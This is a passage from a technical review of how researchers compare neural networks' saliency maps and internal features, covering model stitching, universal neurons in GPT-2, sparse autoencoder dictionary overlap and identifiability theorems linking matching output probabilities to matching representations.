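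On the pneumonia images, the most repeatable method was XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. Its maps had an SSIM of 0.836 between the two InceptionV3 networks and 0.754 between networks with different architectures. For SmoothGrad, the least repeatable method, the scores were 0.270 and 0.184. For both methods, most of the shortfall from a perfect match was present between networks with the same architecture. On the pneumothorax images, two of the eight methods gave more similar maps for networks with different architectures than for networks with the same one.

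These results come from very few networks, so the exact size of the architecture effect is uncertain. The networks also started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, which probably made the two InceptionV3 copies more alike than copies trained from scratch would be.

Architecture seems to matter when researchers compare more networks. Hwang and colleagues found that changing the architecture affected the transfer of adversarial examples more than changing the starting weights or training settings did. Transfer compares gradients indirectly, because an attacker uses one network's gradients to alter an input and then tries that input on another network.

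A second useful baseline is how similar one network's maps are for different images. In *Interpretability of deep neural networks at the model level*, Martins (2021) trained 200 networks per architecture on cartoon faces, then compared different networks' maps for the same face and one network's maps for different faces. If one network's maps for different faces are as similar as different networks' maps for the same face, a high score between networks may reflect only that every picture has a face in the middle.

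### Identifying a network from its maps

Another way to compare maps is to test whether a classifier can tell which network they came from. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks repeatedly with the same architecture and data, changing only the random seed, the order of the training examples or the rate of dropout. For each pair of networks, they trained a logistic regression to identify which of the two had produced a map. If its accuracy is M, the consistency of the pair is

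C = 1 − 2·|M − 0.5|

so a classifier that can only guess gives a consistency of 1, and a perfect one gives 0.

For DenseNet-121 networks that detected fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, average consistency was 33% with SHAP maps and 17% with integrated gradients, so the classifier identified the right network about 83% and 92% of the time, respectively. For most of the networks trained on handwritten digits, consistency was below 7%, although pairs with the same architecture were about equally accurate. Support vector machines, an older kind of model, had a consistency of 94%. This is unsurprising because training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so a new seed should barely change the result.

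*Saliency Maps Contain Network "Fingerprints"* reports a similar result. A network trained on saliency maps from several other networks could learn which of them had made each map. This held for several saliency methods and for both plain convolutional networks and ResNets.

Watson and colleagues conclude that retrained networks learn different features, but their measure cannot establish this, because a small but regular difference is enough to identify a network. Suppose two networks have identical maps except that one always gives a corner pixel a score of 0.01 and the other always gives it 0.02. The classifier will identify the network correctly every time, so consistency is 0, even though the cosine between the maps is almost 1.

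The measure can also overstate consistency. If two networks' maps were independent random noise with the same average, a classifier could do no better than guess, and consistency would be 100%. Watson and colleagues chose a classifier because they considered cosine similarity too insensitive to small differences. A classifier makes sense for checking whether retraining changed anything at all, but the size of the change matters more when comparing features.

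They also argue that the differences come from the networks and not from the saliency methods, because standard measures of explanation quality were only weakly correlated with consistency. This is weak evidence, since a method that was equally unreliable for every architecture could produce the same weak correlation. Their pictures are more informative. Some of the differences were over the heart and lungs, where a real difference in features would matter, and others were in the background.

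### Why two maps may differ

The cause that matters here is a real difference in features. If one network reads ears and the other reads tails, an accurate method should mark different pixels. But the gradient can also be a poor guide to the effect of any change large enough to see. Consider a network with the score

S = x₁ + 0.01·sin(500·x₂)

Suppose a network computes the score x₁ + 0.01·sin(500·x₂). Changing x₂ hardly affects the score, because the sine term always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Yet the gradient for x₂ is 5·cos(500·x₂), which can be as large as 5, while the gradient for x₁ is always 1. A second network with the same sine term in a different input would have a very different saliency map, though the two scores would never differ by more than 0.02.

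Integrated gradients largely solves this problem, because the ripples cancel along the path from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, it gives x₂ a score of at most 0.01. But in Woerl and colleagues' results, it raised the approximate cosine between seeds only from 0.26 to 0.33, so ripples in the gradient probably explain only part of the difference between those networks.

Two networks' saliency maps can also differ because of faults in the saliency method. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, point out that many methods assume that large gradients mark the features relevant to the task. The assumption fails when a feature is saturated, meaning that the network has already responded to it as strongly as it can. Suppose a network's score is 1 for visible ears plus 1 for a visible tail, capped at 1. On a picture with both, a slight change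 to either leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero for both. A second network that uses the same ears and tail but is not saturated will have a quite different map.

Most saliency methods produce one map per image, but several different parts of the image may each be enough for a network to reach its answer. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each photograph into a grid of 49 patches. They searched for minimal sets of patches that, with the rest of the image blurred, kept a network at least 90% as confident as it was on the whole image. The networks in their main comparison averaged about 7 to 13 such sets per image, each with 5 to 9 patches. If two networks can both recognise a cat from its head alone or its tail alone, a method that produces only one map may highlight the head for one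 network and the tail for the other.

### When maps agree for the wrong reasons

Some maps look alike because they depend more on the image than on the network. Woerl and colleagues summarise a 2018 test of this, in which Adebayo and co-workers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. Many popular methods produced maps that barely depended on the higher layers' weights, or that stayed much the same when the network had learned from random labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did best. Jiang and colleagues say most gradient-based methods work mainly like edge detectors. If so, any two networks' maps would agree on where the edges are.

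A simple case is the method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so black pixels always score zero. Suppose 80% of a picture is black, as in many images of handwritten digits, and two networks have unrelated gradients. If we ignore the signs of the scores, the rank correlation between the two networks' maps is still about 0.98.

Arun and colleagues ran a version of the randomisation test on chest X-rays. They randomised the weights of an InceptionV3 network layer by layer, starting from the output. A method passed if its new maps resembled the original ones less than maps of two different X-rays usually resemble each other. Five of the eight methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. XRAI failed on both, although it had the most similar maps across separately trained networks. Its repeatability may therefore come partly from dividing the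 image into regions, which doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

These tests give inconsistent results. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative signals as it works back through the network, passed on both sets of X-rays, but Woerl and colleagues cite the 2018 work as evidence that ignoring those signals makes maps independent of training. A shorter paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), found that randomising the weights or labels did not significantly change plain gradient maps, although plain gradients had been among the better methods in 2018. The choice of threshold may partly explain the inconsistency. Chest X-rays all have a similar layout, so a method whose maps look alike for every X-ray has a threshold that is easy to fall below.

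The test also faces a causal objection, because the trained and random networks receive the same image, which influences both maps. If the image is a white digit on a black background, the trained network does depend on the digit's outline, and the random network's output may too, because the image contains little else. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks. To show that the method is at fault, researchers need a task in which the network uses something other than the most obvious structure. For example, if a network uses only a grey square in the corner, a map that still outlines the digit must be wrong.

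Even a perfectly accurate saliency map shows which pixels a network uses, but not which property of those pixels it uses. Suppose each pixel has a red value and a green value. One network adds them, which measures brightness, and another subtracts green from red, which measures colour. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, but the maps become identical if we discard the signs or show only the magnitude of each pixel's gradient. If red and green are independent and have equal variance, brightness and colour are uncorrelated, so CKA, which compares representations, would be 0 and would detect the difference that the usual kind of saliency map hides. The same could happen if two networks' maps both highlight a cat's body, but one network uses its fur colour and the other uses its shape.

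Two networks can also have the same saliency map for a picture even though they combine features differently. Let e be 1 if a cat's ears are visible and 0 if not, and let t be the same for its tail. One network's score is e·t, which is 1 only if both features are visible. Another's is e + t − e·t, which is 1 if either is visible. For a picture with both features, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each feature a score of ½ in both networks, so the maps are identical. But if a curtain hides the cat's head and leaves its tail visible, the first network's score falls to 0 and the second's stays at 1.

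Real networks differ in this way. Jiang and colleagues removed patches one at a time from their minimal sets and counted the smaller sets that kept at least half of the network's original confidence. A version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had about 3,090 such sets per image. When they changed only its method of normalisation, which rescales activations during processing, the number fell to 673. The second network's confidence fell much faster as patches were removed, although its minimal sets were about as numerous and as large as the first network's.

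### Similar training and similar maps

Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, compared the saliency maps of networks trained by four methods, two ordinary and two adversarial. They used six saliency methods and three sets of photographs. Averaged over thousands of images, the maps of the two adversarially trained networks had a higher rank correlation than those of the two ordinary ones. Maps from an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one were not strongly correlated. Different architectures had strongly correlated maps if they had the same adversarial training.

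This agrees with the inversion results, in which robust networks also looked more alike than ordinary ones, but it doesn't show that robust networks use the same features within the object. Santos and colleagues outlined the main object in 1,200 photographs and found that, for five of the six saliency methods, the adversarially trained network gave the object more weight relative to the background than an ordinary network did. If an object covers 20% of the image and two networks both rank all its pixels above the background but otherwise order the pixels independently, their rank correlation is 0.48. Two networks that both favor the object could therefore have substantially correlated maps without agreeing on the importance of ears, tails or fur.

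Robust training may also make gradients less erratic, which would raise the correlation even if the features stayed the same. A fairer comparison would use the correlation between networks that differ only in their random seed as a baseline, and measure how far the correlation between different architectures falls below it. That baseline might be much higher for robust networks than for ordinary ones.

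Networks that give similar answers may not have similar saliency maps either. The results of Apicella and colleagues suggest that equally accurate models can agree in their predictions and still produce conflicting explanations.

### Testing one network on another's regions

Comparing maps by eye or by cosine leaves open whether the marked pixels matter to either network. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call cross-testing:

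1. Make a saliency map of an image for network A.
2. Start with a blurred copy of the image and restore its pixels in order, beginning with those that matter most to A.
3. Show each partly restored image to network B and record its confidence in the original label.
4. Average B's confidence over all the steps, and call the result s.

Some networks are more confident than others in general, so the researchers rescale the result:

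cross-testing score = (s − b)/(t − b)

where b is network B's average confidence on fully blurred images and t is its average confidence on the originals. A high score means that the regions important to A are enough for B to recognise the object early on. This is closer to the definition of using a feature than a comparison of two maps, because the researchers change the image and observe what the second network does.

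The comparison covered 5,000 ImageNet photographs and used iGOS++, a method that searches for small regions sufficient for a confident answer. Networks of the same type generally had more similar scores than networks of different types. Transformers trained to imitate a convolutional network were closer to convolutional networks than other transformers were. Scores among the newer types were around 0.8, which suggests that these networks share many but not all useful regions.

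Regions chosen for older convolutional networks, VGG19 and an early ResNet-50, worked well for every type of network, but regions chosen for ConvNeXt worked much less well for the older networks. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those the newer ones use.

Another explanation is that older networks perform poorly on any image with parts missing. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed half of each ImageNet photograph at random. A transformer called DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy, but a ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%. An older network might therefore fail on a partly blurred image even when the feature it normally uses is still visible. Regions chosen for that network avoid the problem because the search has already found a partial image that the network can recognise.

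A same-architecture baseline would help to separate these explanations. If regions chosen for one VGG19 also work poorly for a second VGG19 with a different seed, the low scores on ConvNeXt's regions would be weak evidence of a difference between the two architectures. If those regions work well for the second VGG19, the case for a difference in features is stronger, because both VGG19s have the same weakness with missing parts.

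Saliency evidence is strongest when the two networks' maps differ more than maps from the same network trained with different seeds, several methods give the same result, and hiding the marked regions affects the two networks differently. Together, these results would be good evidence that the networks depend on different parts of the image. To learn which property of those parts each network uses, researchers have to change one property at a time, for example by recolouring a cat without altering its outline.

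## Matching the internal features of two networks

Recolouring a cat tests for a property that researchers have already thought of. They can also find an internal feature in one network that seems to match a feature in the other, then investigate what both respond to. Researchers have looked for these matches among single neurons, in whole layers, and in the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn.

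### Pairing neurons

Neurons have no fixed order, so researchers usually pair them by how they respond. They run the same inputs through both networks and calculate, for neuron i in the first and neuron j in the second,

ρᵢⱼ = average of (aᵢ − μᵢ)(bⱼ − μⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ)

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the two activations, μ is a neuron's average activation and σ is its standard deviation. This is an ordinary correlation, which is 1 if the two neurons always rise and fall together.

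In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared four copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. All four had accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. They paired each neuron in one copy with the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. The image patches that most strongly activated the two neurons in each of the best pairs looked almost the same, while the worst-matched neurons seemed to have no counterpart. Matches were closer in the first and fifth convolutional layers than in the layers between them. Matching by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs.

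Some features that had no matching single neuron in another network were still represented there by a group of neurons. When Li and colleagues allowed each neuron only one partner, some neurons had much worse matches. They suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, which leaves the sixth paired with something unrelated. They also found that groups of neurons in different networks span the same low-dimensional subspaces but with different basis vectors. For example, one network might have one neuron for distance north and one for distance east, while a second network has neurons for north-east and north-west. Either pair gives the position exactly, but if the distances north and east are independent and have equal variance, no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

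### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for recurring neurons in copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds. They measured correlations over 100 million tokens of text. A large layer will contain a fairly good match for many neurons by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

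excess correlation = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a neuron in a randomly rotated layer

averaged over the four other copies. The rotation replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, although they acknowledge that no threshold is right in principle. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small language model. A neuron with a good match in one other copy of its model usually had a good match in all the others.

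These shares are low, given that the copies had the same architecture and training data. But two networks could hold the same information in rotated form and have almost no universal neurons, so the shares are a poor guide to how much information the copies have in common.

Many of the universal neurons were easy to describe. One was active when the previous token contained a comma. Others responded to a single letter, a position in the text, a grammatical feature such as the plural, or a topic such as medicine.

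Gurnee and colleagues also compared neurons by their effect on the predicted tokens, which they calculated from the weights. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that make a particular group of tokens more likely became common after about halfway through the network. Near the end, neurons that make such a group less likely were more common. This comparison does not depend on correlated activations, because the copies share a vocabulary, so a neuron's effect on a token such as "1970" can be compared directly between them. It shows that the copies contain similar kinds of neuron in similar places, but not that any particular neuron has a counterpart in another copy.

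Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search in five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of those found at one point were still universal at the next. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than setting all the others to zero. Taken literally, this means that the models barely need the others, about 94% of the neurons studied, which is surprising enough to need confirmation. Even if the result is right, the experiment changed one network at a time, so it shows only that universal neurons are important within their own networks. Neurons that correlate across networks could still respond to different properties.

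### How ears get paired with tails

Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show cats, with both the ears and the tail visible in 90, only the ears in five, and only the tail in five. An ear neuron in one network and a tail neuron in another will have a correlation of 0.94. The correlation is high almost entirely because both neurons are inactive in the 900 photographs without cats. Across the 100 cat photographs alone, it is −0.05.

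Subtracting the rotated baseline hardly helps, because it corrects only for matches that arise by chance. Ear and tail features match because cats have both. In a layer of 4,096 independent neurons with equal variance, the baseline would be about 0.05, which leaves an excess correlation of 0.89.

Recalculating the correlation among cats alone is an easy check, because two slightly noisy ear detectors would still be correlated among them. However, the researcher has to know that cats are the right group, and some different features also occur together among cats.

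The risk that two correlated neurons respond to different properties depends on the feature. Commas appear in all sorts of text, so few other properties consistently occur with them, and two neurons that both track commas over 100 million tokens probably respond to commas. Medical text has drug names, Latin terms and a typical layout, so two "medical" neurons could respond to different ones. Gurnee and colleagues raise the related possibility that near-duplicate neurons within one network respond to the same common feature but also to different rare ones. The rare features would barely affect a correlation measured over ordinary text.

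### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can work with another's representation. A researcher takes the first ℓ layers of network A and the remaining layers of network B, and puts a small connecting layer s between them:

stitched network = B₍after ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ A₍up to ℓ₎

The weights of A and B stay fixed while s is trained. In image networks, s usually computes weighted sums of A's channels at each position, so that it can translate between the representations without learning the task. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error rate minus B's.

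*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) reported that stitching two networks together lowered accuracy only slightly in many settings. For pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in their starting weights, the drop was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. For ImageNet networks trained with and without labels, it was at most about 5. Stitching in an untrained network caused a much larger drop, especially at later layers, so the connecting layer alone could not explain the small drops between trained networks. In one comparison, the similarity measure CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the drop in accuracy never exceeded 3 points.

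Better layers also improved weaker networks. For example, early layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. The name comes from the novel's opening line about happy families.

The two-number example shows why this conclusion doesn't follow from a low penalty. When the correct label is the sign of x₁ + x₂ and r = 0.9, networks A and B are each right on 92.8% of inputs. If we stitch A's hidden unit to B's output, the connecting layer gives B's output x₁ instead of x₂. The stitched network is still right on 92.8% of inputs, so the penalty is zero even though A and B share no feature.

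Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed the same thing with trained networks in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the colour. They then stitched the two together using images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tried, joining the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers gave higher accuracy than the digit network alone.

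The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape that it did not use. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour, which contain no digit information, and stitched it to a network trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the connecting layer only on patches of colour. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on digits.

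They also tried harder tasks with ResNet-50 networks. In one test, they replaced the early layers with artificial activations, each made by adding noise to a random vector for its class.

| Source of early layers | Source of late layers | Stitched before the first block | Before the fourth block | Before the final layer | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Photographs with altered textures | 58.4% | 65.3% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
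| Photographs with altered textures | ImageNet photographs | 10.6% | 30.3% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Songs of ten kinds of bird | 15.4% | 46.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Made-up activations | ImageNet photographs | 4.8% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases because the representations are clustered by class. A connecting layer can map one set of well-separated clusters onto another whatever the clusters are based on. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the made-up activations, which made the clusters overlap. The failure in the second row may have little to do with different features, because the network trained on altered textures reached only 56% accuracy on its own images.

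Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, had already suggested that late layers are easy to stitch because of clustering. They found that robust and ordinary networks could be stitched at any layer without losing accuracy, although the stitched network was often no longer robust. When they stitched a robust network to itself, accuracy rose and robustness fell. The two halves already matched perfectly, so even a simple connecting layer must do more than translate between their features.

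Early layers are a better test on natural images, because they have not yet grouped the images by class. The made-up activations failed at early layers, though Smith and colleagues trained the connecting layer only briefly and think longer training might have helped. Bansal and colleagues found that the first half of a network trained only to tell animals from objects could replace the same layers in a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. This is reasonable evidence that networks share early features, such as the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in several architectures. At late layers, a low penalty may mostly show that both networks separate the classes well.

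### Stitching with rebuilt images

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a way to stop the connecting layer from turning ears into tails. They rebuild images from A's representation, starting from random noise, and train the layer to reproduce B's own response to each rebuilt image. If A responds only to ears, the rebuilt image should contain ears but no tail. B then responds as if there were no cat, so the layer cannot learn to turn ears into tails.

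They tested this by stitching together an ordinary network and a CIFAR-10 network that relied on a pixel whose colour matched the class. Standard stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers, but with rebuilt images, agreement quickly fell to chance. Networks that differed only in their random seeds still agreed much more than chance, and pairs of robust networks agreed more than pairs that included an ordinary one.

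The method works only if the target is B's response. When Athanasiadis and colleagues instead used the class labels of the original photographs, the false match returned, because the connecting layer could again learn to turn any predictive feature into the right answer. In standard stitching, the connecting layer learned to use coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training.

The repaired version still has the weaknesses of image inversion. A low score may come from fine details that the search happened to alter. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check their results against.

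### Dictionaries of a single network

Since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers now compare the items in sparse autoencoders' dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations h into a long list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from it:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few items active. Each item has an encoder direction, a row of W₁ that determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, a column of W₂ that it contributes to the rebuilt activations.

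If the items were the network's true features, two dictionaries of the same network should contain the same items. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 items on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different starting weights. They paired the items one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. An item counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

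Dictionaries trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their items. Dictionaries of about 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. When nine dictionaries of the Pythia layer were compared, about 35% of the items in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Many of the unmatched items had clear explanations, so an item that is easy to interpret may be missing from another dictionary.

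Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its training as robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier reports of over 90% overlap came from smaller dictionaries that used a different method of keeping items inactive. Their own dictionaries of that type also overlapped more.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues examined what the unshared items do in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each item of one dictionary in the other 95. On average, an item reappeared in about 75% of them, but most items reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the test used only decoder directions.

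Removing a set of recurring items damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many non-recurring items, which were active less often. Explanations of the non-recurring items mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as explanations of the recurring ones. Although the non-recurring items rarely reappeared individually, those in one dictionary spanned much the same subspace as those in another. Li and colleagues found a similar result for neurons, but they compared separate networks rather than separate dictionaries for the same network.

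Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much data a dictionary needs. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens' worth of a model's activations and compared them with one trained on 500 million. For Google's Gemma 2 2B model, the share of items that passed Paulo and Belrose's test was:

| Type of sparse autoencoder | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
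|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

The smaller dictionaries often did nearly as well as the largest one on standard tests, such as how well the rebuilt activations preserved the model's predictions. Two dictionaries can therefore work about equally well while sharing few closely matched items. Being paired was, by itself, weak evidence that two items represented the same feature. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK items, but in a ReLU dictionary, one pair on which they agreed had low cosine similarity and matched an item for the word "average" with one for mathematical formatting.

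To judge how much of the shortfall comes from having less data, we would also need to know the overlap between two dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens and found an overlap of only 42%, so much of the shortfall could remain even with plenty of data.

### Dictionaries of different networks

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Ghosh and colleagues each studied dictionaries of a single network, whose features stayed the same throughout. If dictionaries of two different networks share 30% of their items, researchers need to compare that figure with the overlap between two dictionaries of the same network before concluding that the networks differ. They need a second random seed to interpret saliency maps for the same reason.

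Researchers can match features from two dictionaries of the same network by comparing their directions, because both dictionaries refer to the same neurons. An ear feature and a tail feature have different directions even if cat pictures often show both. Separate networks have no neurons in common, so researchers instead correlate the features' activations on ordinary data. This can pair an ear feature in one network with a tail feature in the other, because ears and tails often appear together.

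Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched dictionaries in this way for related language models, such as Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. They paired each item in one dictionary with the item in the other whose activations correlated most with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, and kept only pairs whose items shared at least one keyword among their five most activating tokens. Then they used RSA and a related score to test whether the paired items were arranged similarly in both models.

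The reported similarity between middle layers is high, well above that of randomly paired items. The claim is that features are related to one another in similar ways across the models, not that the models have identical features. For instance, earlier work had found the months of the year arranged in a circle in several models.

The filtering makes the result harder to interpret because removing poor matches before scoring raised the scores considerably. Random pairs are also an easy baseline to beat. Suppose one model's features for the ears of cats, dogs and rabbits were paired with another's features for their tails. If both models placed related animals close together, the two arrangements would be similar even though every pair was wrong. Lan and colleagues therefore have better evidence that these models organise concepts alike than that their features respond to the same properties.

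A crosscoder avoids the pairing step because it is a single dictionary trained on two networks' activations at once. Each item in the dictionary has one decoder direction per network. If an item contributes to only one network's activations, researchers treat it as exclusive to that network. Correlated features can still produce misleading results. For networks A and B at r = 0.9, one item that tracks x₁ + x₂ can account for 95% of the variance in each hidden unit. Training that favours few active items could easily settle on this item, which would then look like a shared feature.

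### What interventions would add

Researchers can test a match by changing something and checking whether both networks respond alike, but some changes can't distinguish a neuron that detects ears from one that detects tails. For example, if they switch off the ear neuron in one network and the tail neuron in the other, both networks get worse at recognising cats.

Substitution, which replaces one internal feature with its supposed counterpart, can fail in the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark that uses ablation and substitution to test matches between dictionaries trained with different seeds. Substituting features between networks on ordinary data amounts to stitching one feature at a time. Network B is still 92.8% accurate when x₁ replaces x₂ in its hidden unit. If we first replace x₂ in the inputs with random values, B's answers with the substitution match its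 normal answers only half the time.

The inputs therefore have to change too. A fuller test of a matched pair would have four steps:

1. Find the pair by correlation on ordinary data.
2. Alter some inputs so that the property thought to activate the first network's feature changes while its usual companions stay the same, for example by covering a cat's ears but not its tail.
3. Check that both internal features respond, then repeat the test with the property thought to activate the second network's feature.
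4. Change each internal feature directly, by a comparable amount, and check that the two networks' outputs shift in the same way.

The third step would expose an ear detector paired with a tail detector. The fourth tests whether both networks use the feature.

Gurnee and colleagues carried out something close to the fourth step. They fixed a neuron in the last layer of one copy of GPT-2 medium at higher and higher values. The model became less certain about the next token, while the correct token's rank stayed mostly the same. They found another neuron with the opposite effect, and a similar pair in GPT-2 small. Both models therefore contain neurons that control certainty, but these results don't show whether the same inputs activate them.

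The same approach would work for a crosscoder. Researchers could take an item that looks shared, alter the inputs so that its likely components vary independently, and check whether the activations along its two directions still rise and fall together. For the item that tracks x₁ + x₂, the activations would stop rising and falling together once x₂ is replaced at random.

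## When identical outputs determine what happens inside

Networks that give the same output for every possible input use the same input features by definition, but they can compute that output differently, as the two XOR networks did. Networks whose outputs match only on a dataset may not even use the same input features.

Under some conditions, networks with matching outputs must also have matching representations. The theorems that establish this require the networks to agree on the probability of every label, not just on the most likely one. Two networks that output "cat" with 60% and 90% confidence therefore don't count as matching.

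### Equal probabilities and the last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the basic result for a family of networks that includes standard image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. Let h(x) be the representation just before the output, a list of M numbers. Each label y has its own list of M weights, w_y, and its score is the dot product w_y·h(x). The network turns these scores into probabilities:

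p(y|x) = exp(w_y·h(x)) / Σ exp(w_z·h(x)), summed over all labels z

Suppose a second network, with representation h′ and weights w′, gives the same probabilities. The proof takes three steps:

1. Divide the probability of label y by that of label z, and take the logarithm. The sum in the formula cancels, which leaves (w_y − w_z)·h(x) = (w′_y − w′_z)·h′(x).
2. Write down this equation for M different pairs of labels. Together they say that L·h(x) = L′·h′(x), where each row of the tables L and L′ is the difference between two labels' weights.
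3. If L and L′ can be inverted, then h(x) = L⁻¹L′·h′(x).

One network's representation is therefore a fixed, reversible linear transformation of the other's. A linear probe can read exactly the same properties from both. Distances and angles between inputs may still differ, so CKA and RSA scores need not be high.

The third step depends on what Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. If the last representation has M numbers, the condition requires M pairs of labels whose weight differences are linearly independent, and therefore at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 has more than enough labels, since it chooses between about 50,000 tokens and M is at most 1,600. Many image classifiers have too few. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, M is 512 but there are only ten labels, so equal probabilities would fix at most nine weighted sums of the 512 numbers.

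The theorem also applies only to the inputs on which the networks' probabilities match. On a dataset where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, a network that uses x₁ and one that uses x₂ can have identical probabilities and representations.

Roeder and colleagues tested the result with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of each network's neurons that correlate most strongly with each other. The average of these correlations is 1 if one representation is a reversible linear transformation of the other. In an artificial task with 18 labels and two numbers in the representation, the average rose to its maximum during training. In networks trained without labels on CIFAR-10, it increased with the amount of data and the number of hidden units. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers correlated more strongly than three earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover.

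The GPT-2 result fits the theorem but doesn't strictly test it, because the four models have representations of different sizes and don't give the same probabilities as each other. Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is only useful in practice if nearly equal probabilities lead to nearly equivalent representations.

### When the probabilities are only close

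Identical outputs often don't determine what happens inside a network. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two networks' probabilities can be as small as we like while their representations remain far from being linear transformations of each other.

The construction is easiest to picture with two numbers in the representation. The images of each class form a cluster in the direction of that class's label weights, and the clusters form a ring. A second network has the same clusters in a different order around the ring, chosen so that no linear transformation turns one order into the other. If we lengthen all the label weights, both networks become more confident in the correct label and their probabilities converge, but the clusters don't move. As the length of the weights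 rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the networks' probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their representations never exceeded 0.001.

Two networks with nearly identical outputs can still have different representations if they assign different probabilities to very unlikely labels. Suppose that for a picture of a truck, one network gives "truck" a probability of 0.99989, "ship" 0.0001 and "horse" 0.00001, and the other swaps the last two values. The KL divergence is only 0.0002. But the representation depends on the logarithms of ratios between probabilities, and the logarithm of the ship-to-horse ratio is 2.3 in one network and −2.3 in the other. Making both small probabilities ten times smaller would cut the divergence by a factor of ten and leave those logarithms unchanged.

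Such tiny probabilities may reflect a real difference in features. A network that rates a picture of a truck as more likely to be a ship than a horse probably weighs the picture's properties differently from a network with the opposite ranking. The ranking barely affects the training loss, which depends almost entirely on the probability given to the correct label. Two networks can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss with representations that are not linearly related.

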